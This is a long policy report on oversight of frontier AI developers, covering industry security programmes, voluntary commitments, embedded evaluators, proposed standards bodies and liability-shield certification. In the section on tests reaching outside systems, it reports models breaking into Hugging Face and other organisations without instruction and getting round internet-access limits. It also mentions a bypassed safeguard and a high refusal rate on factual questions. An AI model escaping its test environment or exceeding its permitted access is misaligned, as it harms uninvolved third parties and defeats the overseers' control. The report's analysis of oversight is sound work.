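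Anthropic also gains influence. It wants to help the software industry create new standards for a time when AI models are powerful hacking tools, and it has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing's. Anthropic decides who gets its most capable tools first, and Glasswing has drawn an antitrust complaint.

The project also brings publicity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls it a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. There is some evidence that Mythos is better at the related skill of carrying out attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

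### Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives approved defenders access to models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a package of these models, the company's coding tool, Codex, and a related security product. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced "Red" and "Blue" versions and announced partnerships with 16 large security vendors, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*.

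The following month OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. This is ten times Anthropic's original offer of credits, though again much of it is the supplier's own services at a price the supplier sets. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reports that OpenAI wanted defenders to use this support within six months. A six-month subsidy may work as a free trial, because an organisation that has built its security checks around Codex will find it inconvenient to leave.

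The security vendors bring OpenAI more customers. In OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike are among the firms building its models into products they sell.

Patch the Planet is the part of Daybreak closest to a public good. OpenAI founded it with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects repair flaws as well as find them. More than 30 projects, including the programming language Python and the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had agreed to take part when ITPro reported on it. It is not clear how many flaws the projects have repaired as a result.

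### What developers tell one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for AI safety, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes testing guidance that anyone can use. It also helped set up a fund for safety research, with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. One member's discovery can protect the others, and the members also gain a common voice in debates about regulation. But developers outside the Forum may never hear the warnings, and outsiders cannot see how much the members share. A member could withhold information about an embarrassing failure while still learning from other members' failures.

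In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each company ran its own safety tests through the other's ordinary API, with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in one set of factual tests, while its own reasoning models answered more often but also made more things up. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse.

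The exercise cost little, earned Anthropic and OpenAI goodwill, and let each look for faults the other might have missed. But they tested models already on sale, so the results could not delay a release. Each also needed its competitor's permission to test. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said access for safety testing would continue.

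### Scoring the White House promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having outsiders test their models, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point only if those documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

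| | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Average of 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. That result is hard to interpret, because a company with good security may prefer not to describe it, and some of the 11 mostly did not develop models. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not evidence that they had kept the other commitments. Some scores may also be too generous, since the researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves.

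The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. This is weak evidence that the Forum improves its members' behaviour, because early signatories also tended to score higher. A more basic defect, which Wang and colleagues also identify, was that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments. Even a company that kept every promise therefore had no agreed means of proving it.

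### When tests reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test, although nobody had told them to attack it. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly.

More disclosures followed, including one about an Australian government website. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the allegation yet.

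OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run. In September, after another model got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and testing of its most capable models with outside tools. Anthropic suspended cybersecurity tests by outside firms and halted some of its riskier training for several weeks.

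These pauses delayed the companies' work, so they are some evidence that the companies will give up progress for safety. But each company chose what to stop and when to restart. The incidents also show that testing can harm people who have no part in it. A developer bears only some of the loss if a model escapes, so it may spend too little on isolating its tests even if it tests thoroughly.

AI developers usually bring in outside testers just before a release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a model with bad aims could cause harm before then, during training or internal tests. Outside testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks, and that several testers may have to share one connection with a cap on its use. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, added that testers have to stay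 on good terms with developers because access is voluntary.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send staff to work inside the company.

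Apollo Research has the most clearly described task. It is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine whether models act as their developers intend, known as alignment, and how OpenAI monitors its largest training run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. Depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, which is much more access than most outside testers have had.

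The assessors still have less access than an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. That could discourage a worried employee from pointing out something the assessors have missed.

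OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can use a process to get the company's statement on things they learn informally. They can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they feared the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the September pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to a voluntary accord it signed at the White House and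 did not mention Altman's promise.

The critics are right about the difference in access, though a four-month pilot may be a reasonable step towards the full promise. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and other assessors should seek the same term. If Apollo reports no problem, readers can then judge whether there was none or whether it lacked the access to find one. The FirstNet auditors could report the limits on their access because they worked for the government.

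### What governments can check for themselves

The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it had no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In November, the head of its parent institute was running the centre.

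The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or suppress the results, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding.

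The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times the centre's budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year. It has also published results on new models, such as its finding about Mythos Preview. Despite its larger budget, it has no right to see every model and, like the centre, relies on developers' cooperation.

The American centre's $10 million budget is small for this work. A serious unpublished flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds tests for AI models. A test built from 100 purchased flaws would therefore cost $5 million to $10 million, which could use up the whole budget. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI spent about $1.2 million of computing credits on a single scan of Linux.

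A government with so little capacity can read a developer's safety report but will struggle to repeat the tests behind it.

### Is anyone fixing the flaws?

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
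| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly, without an outside check, so not all of the reports come from the confirmed flaws in the row above.

Maintainers had repaired about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. In May they had repaired 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14 per cent, and Anthropic expected many more repairs soon because its reports were recent. The two percentages cover different kinds of flaw, but comparing them provides no evidence that maintainers are catching up.

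Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has followed the project since it began. His figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) imply that about 2,560 flaws had reached maintainers by early September, when Anthropic had counted 421 repairs. Over the next eight weeks, therefore, maintainers received more than 300 reports a week and repaired about 26 flaws a week. At that pace, they would need over three years to deal with the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. Maintainers will reject some of the reports, which would shorten the queue, but someone has to read those reports first.

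Volunteers now do some of that reading instead of Anthropic. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's maintainers had published 34 reports from a scanning service that Anthropic launched in October. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had nine still to assess. This is a small sample from one project, but it fits Garrity's earlier finding that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

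VulnCheck also counts only 217 repairs, because it uses Anthropic's list of individual findings instead of the summary figures. Anthropic hides many details on that list until a disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap between its count and VulnCheck's. VulnCheck compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 possible flaws, which makes the maintainers look slower than they are, since most of those flaws were never reported to them. The repair rate for the 5,087 reports is 4 per cent on VulnCheck's count and 12 per cent on Anthropic's.

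Anthropic accepts that there are too few people to check and repair flaws, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Even so, its support for open source has been mostly computing credits. It gave $4 million in cash at the start and has also hired six security firms to check findings. Paying maintainers for their time would probably do more for the public than another scan.

A software fix protects users only after they install it. An Anthropic researcher reported a serious Linux flaw that attackers could exploit over the internet. The central maintainers fixed it in mid-October, but at the end of the month two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable.

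Much less is known about the flaws that companies found in their own products. Businesses using Claude Security repaired more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and companies can usually repair their own code faster than volunteers can. But Anthropic's figure of 129,000 counts flaws that partners found and verified, and it is not known how many they have repaired.

By November, attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. Defenders may have repaired the dangerous ones in time, most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or attackers may not have got to them yet. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many computers still run the unrepaired code.

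## The proposed standards body for frontier AI

An AI developer that tests its own models decides what to test, who may watch and whether a bad result should delay the release. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that a new American standards body take over some of these decisions. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning such a body, but without the government supervisor that Hassabis had wanted.

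Hassabis's proposal followed a month of improvised regulation. In June the US commerce secretary put two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls a few days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got round one of Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic disputed how serious this was, according to TechCentral. Anthropic had to switch off both models worldwide. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes how the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure. OpenAI avoided the same treatment by first offering its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-vetted partners.

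### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis models the body on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation, with the federal government overseeing it. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract leading experts and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The paper does not give their share of the seats, but Hassabis told Axios he wanted an independent majority, alongside members from industry and government.

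The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and set a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", whichever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Models below it would be exempt, which would spare most start-ups and universities.

At first, developers would voluntarily submit each frontier model up to 30 days before release. The government was already pressing them to hand over models a month ahead, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, so the main change would be who did the testing. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. It would also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.

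Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests frequently, perhaps every quarter at first.

Hassabis would encourage but not require other precautions, such as vetting key staff and publishing technical details. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. FINRA has no comparable role, because it polices how brokers behave and does not tell all of them to trade less.

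Hassabis wants the body to update the threshold for testing as models improve, but a model does not become safer when competitors overtake it. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80, and a model with that score can help someone make a biological weapon. If the body later raises the threshold to 90, a new model that scores 85 would not be tested, although it is at least as dangerous as the first. The body could avoid this by also setting a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability.

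### Where the privilege lies

Hassabis wants every frontier developer to have to pass the tests before entering the American market, once the tests have proved reliable. Until then, a developer that takes part receives little beyond what he calls prestige. Once passing is mandatory, the body would issue a certificate that the law requires, as the credit rating agencies did.

Only one body would issue the certificate. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, several licensed regulators compete, and developers may choose the most lenient. A single body would remove that risk, but a developer that found it slow or biased could not apply to another. The companies that fund the body would also gain an advantage over newcomers if the tests happened to suit their models and procedures.

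Safety is also a good reason to make the step compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer leads by three months and is the only one to wait 30 days for a review, it gives up about a third of its lead. If every developer has to wait, none of them falls behind an American rival by waiting. The loss may be smaller, because a review can overlap with the company's own final checks, but a voluntary system still puts the most careful company at a disadvantage.

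TechCentral points out that the government could still block a model that had passed, because it would keep the export-control powers it used in June. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, called the June order "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any developer. Investors in the chartered companies faced the same problem.

The condition would also have limited effect abroad. Access to American customers is the only incentive Hassabis offers foreign developers to take the tests, as ITPro notes. That may be enough for a company that sells its models to American businesses, but it is a weak incentive for a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, since anyone can download them and nobody can recall them. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

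### How the supervisor dropped out

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day of its publication. Elon Musk of xAI called it "a good starting point for discussions". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the American drug regulator.

The White House nevertheless considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. The journalist 李 gives the fullest public account, in Chinese, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises reporting by the technology news site The Information. 李 reports that the draft stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier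 AI*, says that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both may be true, since officials may have listened to Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

The three companies were discussing a standards body by early September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with the other two, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority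 for Frontier AI.

The Standards Authority would have four main functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the developers' voluntary promises into specific requirements
- certifying independent auditors.

The third function would address the main defect of the White House promises of 2023 and 2024, which included no agreed way to check whether companies kept them.

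The working group had not decided whether the Standards Authority would test models itself, who could join it, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Some members thought the centre had too few resources to cover every frontier model, and wanted to add to the tests it already runs. Nobody has said what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

The names discussed for senior posts included Krishnan, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and the researcher Paul Christiano. According to 李, the group had not approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano have the expertise, but both would need to declare other interests. METR has reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's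 invitation and might need the Standards Authority's certificate. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government centre.

As of early December, the Standards Authority is best treated as a plan. A news aggregator reported in October that it had formally launched, but no announcement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic confirms this. *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, still described it as a plan on 4 October. In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was asking developers to agree on common rules for evaluating models, according to 24.kg's *OpenAI призывает принять единый стандарт безопасности в сфере ИИ*. He also suggested a shared limit on development, defined by a measure that can be tracked at every company. Developers would not exceed the limit until they could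 understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified level. He would have had less reason to ask for common rules if the Standards Authority had already been issuing standards.

Other groups are also developing standards. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and six governments signed a "Paris call" that includes a promise to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed, so the Standards Authority's three founders do not agree on everything. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish international standards for discussion, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

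### Amodei's agency

Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all want outside testing of frontier models before release and a US-led body that can limit access to dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They disagree about who should hold that power. In June Amodei proposed a federal regulator, like the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory authority to block unsafe models.

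In September Amodei added a plan that did not have to wait for Congress. Its three steps were to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. It could not take the second alone, and he thought companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law even to discuss it.

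WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 November he returned to legislation, calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains that his proposed risk assessments would cover models that developers use only internally. A review 30 days before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during training or internal use, as happened at Hugging Face.

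If the government licensed private testers, Amodei's design would also give them a privilege, because every frontier developer would have to buy a test from one of them. The government could withdraw a tester's licence for poor work, but it would have no such power over the Standards Authority, which would not be licensed.

### Tests by rivals and the White House Accord

Musk has suggested a cheaper alternative, in which rival developers test each other's models. Rivals have the skills and computers to do it and no reason to overlook a fault, but they have a commercial reason to exaggerate one, and there would be nobody to settle a dispute over the results. Two developers that test each other every year may also become lenient. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but too late to delay either company's launches.

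On 29 September the White House published a one-page accord signed by six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Each company is supposed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside assessor, and an independent board committee that receives the findings of both the team and the assessor. The controls cover dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

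The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests this commitment could be the most important part of the accord if it protects such meetings from antitrust claims. The accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former US government negotiator of national security agreements with companies, objects that the wording does not commit the companies to adopting the controls. They state only that they "believe" each of them "should" do so, and their only firm promise is to meet.

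The accord has become somewhat more specific. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Outsiders will find it easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year than whether the auditor is any good. A company that misses the deadline for hiring one faces no stated penalty.

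### The designs side by side

| | Hassabis's body, final stage | Standards Authority, as planned | Amodei's agency | Tests by rivals | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Funder** | Mostly AI developers | Presumably its founders | Presumably taxpayers | Each developer | Each signatory |
| **Board** | Independent majority | Undecided | Not applicable | None | A committee of each company's own board |
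| **Duty** | Test models and update the tests | Write standards, certify auditors, perhaps test | Test models or license testers | Test a rival's models | Run controls and hire an assessor |
| **Privilege** | A pass that the US market requires | None reported | Compulsory customers for any licensed testers | None | Possibly some antitrust protection |
| **Sanction** | Exclusion from the US market | None reported | A ban on training or release | Bad publicity | Bad publicity |
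| **Government role** | Oversees the body | None | Holds the power | None | Convenes the companies |

The planned Standards Authority is self-regulation under this report's definition. It would become part of an exchange of duty for privilege only if a government later required its certificate or gave its members legal protection.

### The case for an industry body

A private body can start work before Congress passes a law, and it can change its tests quickly as the models change. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a test that took a year to approve might be obsolete before anyone used it.

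The open process for writing American standards is probably slower because it works by consensus. In June the American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards organisations, invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write a framework for managing frontier AI risks (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). This gives outsiders a say from the start, but such a varied group will take time to agree.

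The industry can also afford experts whom the government has not hired. If the Standards Authority spent $99 million a year, as the nuclear operators' institute did in 2010, it would have about ten times the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. Three founders would each pay $33 million, less than 0.05 per cent of the $81 billion Anthropic raised by selling shares to the public in November.

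Funding from three companies is precarious, though, because any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving. If a fixed formula set the fees and members had to give several years' notice before withdrawing, it would be harder for a founder to punish the Standards Authority for an unwelcome result.

A common procedure would also help developers and their customers plan. Under Hassabis's scheme, they would know the tests before a launch and have an agreed way to repair faults found afterwards, neither of which they had in June.

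### The case against it

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion". He compares the proposal with the Basel committee, which sets rules for banks, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. In his view, these worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. A standards body need not impose the penalties itself. The Basel committee has no legal power over any bank, but national regulators write its rules into their own law. If governments did the same with the Standards Authority's rules, its lack of powers would matter less.

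Critics also object to who would write the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts that developers have knowledge a regulator needs, but insists in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that companies that might benefit from weak oversight cannot write their own rules. It wants a government authority to ultimately set mandatory standards, and accuses developers of weakening their safety commitments over the past year. Stan reports that Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

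Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information, more cynically, that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by creating an institution, whether or not it solves the problem. The Standards Authority's founders already belong to the Forum, so they should be able to name something the new body would do that the Forum cannot. They could plausibly point to certifying auditors, but not to publishing more guidance.

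TechCentral, a South African publication, criticizes the board Hassabis envisages for having no place for African governments, even though the board would help decide which models reach their countries. The open-source members might come from anywhere, but they would not represent any country's public.

### Meta and the open-model developers

Zuckerberg and Huang both questioned the need for new AI rules. Huang is not a neutral judge, because Nvidia might lose chip sales if a standards body slowed development. The working group does not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta, but if Meta's models later reached the threshold, the company could have to follow standards that three of its competitors had written.

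Many developers of open models are in the same position, and some people in the industry fear that the Standards Authority will become a barrier to entry that also keeps them out of the rule-making. Their concern is reasonable even if the founders mean well. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and change a safeguard overnight. A developer that publishes its weights can do neither once people have copied them. If a standard required developers to repair faults after release, meeting it would be routine for the founders and almost impossible for an open developer.

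Open models should still be tested. Nobody can recall a published model, so finding a dangerous ability before release matters more than it does for a model kept on a company's own servers. A standard can require every developer to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that outsiders cannot easily unlock it, without prescribing methods that only a closed developer can use. Open developers are more likely to trust the result if they have seats on the board from the start. Hassabis offered them seats, but the Standards Authority's founders have not announced any.

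Meta and Nvidia did sign the White House Accord five days after the plan for the Standards Authority became public. They may have preferred the Accord because it lets each company control its own compliance.

### Would the designs police the industry?

Expulsion worked for FINRA and the nuclear operators' institute because a firm could hardly stay in business without membership. Hassabis's final stage and Amodei's agency would both have a comparable threat, the loss of the American market. The Standards Authority has no such threat so far. It could acquire one without a new law if insurers or large customers refused to deal with developers that lacked its approval. Banks and hospitals that buy AI models might insist on that approval, but none is known to have promised to.

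Nuclear operators also policed one another strictly because each suffered from the others' accidents. AI developers share some losses too. For example, the order against Anthropic in June led OpenAI to restrict its own launch. But when one developer has to switch off a model, its customers can move to a rival, whereas most nuclear operators were regional monopolies and had few customers to gain from another's shutdown. Developers may also profit together from a test that is easy to pass, as Nasdaq's dealers did from wide spreads. Because of these mixed incentives, people from outside the industry need to control the board. Hassabis's proposed independent majority meets that condition if the industry does not choose the independent members, but he has not said who would choose them.

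A private body that could keep a product off the American market would probably need a public agency to review its decisions. FINRA's powers have survived in court largely because it is subordinate to the SEC. Hassabis does not name an agency for this role, and the obvious candidate, the Commerce Department's small testing centre, would need many more staff.

Slow appeals would also be a problem. After the Alpine case, a broker facing an expedited expulsion can keep trading until the SEC has reviewed it. Under the same rule, an AI developer could release a model that had failed its test while the government considered the appeal. If the developer had published the weights, a later ruling against it would be useless. The law would have to let the supervising agency order a short delay, and the agency would need enough experts to decide the appeal before the delay ran out. Amodei's agency would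 avoid the question of private power but would need even more experts.

Academics exposed the Nasdaq dealers because prices were public and outsiders could check them. The Standards Authority could publish each model's results and the incidents that developers report to it, while keeping the test questions secret. Its founders have not said whether it will. Under the accord, the assessor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may learn nothing. The company also chooses and pays the assessor, as AT&T does with the firm that verifies FirstNet's users.

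## Legal protection in exchange for certification

A government that wants private certifiers to check AI developers can make certification compulsory, as Hassabis eventually would. It can also make certification voluntary and reward the developers that agree to it. The reward that American policymakers have discussed most is protection from lawsuits.

### Regulatory markets

The idea comes mainly from Hadfield and Clark's scheme of competing private regulators, which they call "regulatory markets". Suppose the government sets a required outcome, such as that a model must not help criminals break into hospital computers. One regulator might send inspectors to read a developer's records, while another might use AI agents to attack the model day and night. Developers can compare the regulators' prices and methods and switch whenever they like.

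The government doesn't need to know which method is better, as long as it can tell whether models are helping criminals. It's harder to tell whether models are contributing to rare disasters.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on this scheme but makes it voluntary. Ball offers developers a safe harbour as an incentive to take part, which Hadfield and Clark's scheme doesn't need because the law would require developers to hire a regulator.

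### Ball's proposal, step by step

Dean Ball wrote the paper while he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit organisation that promotes private certification of AI. His scheme works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers. Applicants must show technical and legal expertise and independence from the AI industry.
2. Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards.
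3. Developers choose whether to take part. The certifier audits those that do once a year and certifies the ones that meet its standards.
4. In exchange, nobody can sue a certified developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The shield falls if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier can also withdraw it if the developer stops complying.
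6. The commission audits the certifiers periodically and can revoke the licence of one that was negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

Tort law lets people claim damages from whoever wrongfully injured them or damaged their property. Under Ball's scheme, pensioners robbed by a swindler using a certified model could sue the swindler but not the developer. They could still sue the developer if the model escaped from the developer's own tests and robbed them. The scheme would therefore not have protected OpenAI from claims over the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was running the models itself. A shorter version in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, extends the protection to all tort liability. That version might have protected OpenAI unless a court found its conduct reckless or grossly negligent.

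The commission would judge applicants mainly on whether they could do the technical work, and would have no broad power to make rules. Ball suggests that lawmakers could later set targets for certifiers, such as a maximum number of injuries linked to models from the developers they cover. Until then, the government would approve methods without measuring outcomes, which is the check Hadfield and Clark rely on.

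### The case for a shield

Ball thinks courts are badly placed to set safety standards for AI. Judges and juries would have to settle technical questions on which experts disagree, and one bad ruling could disrupt the whole industry. Victims also tend to sue the company with the most money, which may not be the one most at fault. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus injured somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue.

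Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85 per cent under the American programme for people injured by vaccines. But his proposal has no equivalent fund, so victims of misuse would have to recover their losses from the person who misused the model, who may be impossible to trace or have no money.

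He also compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies, which people generally cannot sue over a customer's crimes. But an AI developer can train its model not to write a swindler's script, whereas a telephone company can't build a line that blocks a swindler's calls. Ball himself lists monitoring customers for illegal requests as a useful safeguard. He acknowledges that the companies with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. They are therefore a better precedent for granting legal protection in exchange for following compulsory rules than for following voluntary ones.

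### Which developers would join

A developer that considers only its costs will join if

chance of a claim × loss from the claim > cost of certification

The figures below are invented. In this example, the shield covers every claim over misuse, and certification costs include the certifier's fees, staff time and any extra safeguards. The two developers' models are equally dangerous, but the small developer has only $20 million and would go bankrupt before paying more than that.

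| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a major misuse claim | 2% | 2% |
| Harm to victims | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Most the developer could lose | $5 billion | $20 million |
| Expected liability per year | $100 million | $400,000 |
| Cost of certification per year | $30 million | $2 million |
| Gain from joining | $70 million | −$1.6 million |

Only the large developer joins, although the small one's model could do just as much damage. Voluntary legal protection attracts companies with a lot of money to lose, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones. A specialised certifier for start-ups, which Ball thinks might emerge, would have to charge less than $400,000 to persuade the small developer to join. Customers could also persuade it by refusing to buy uncertified models.

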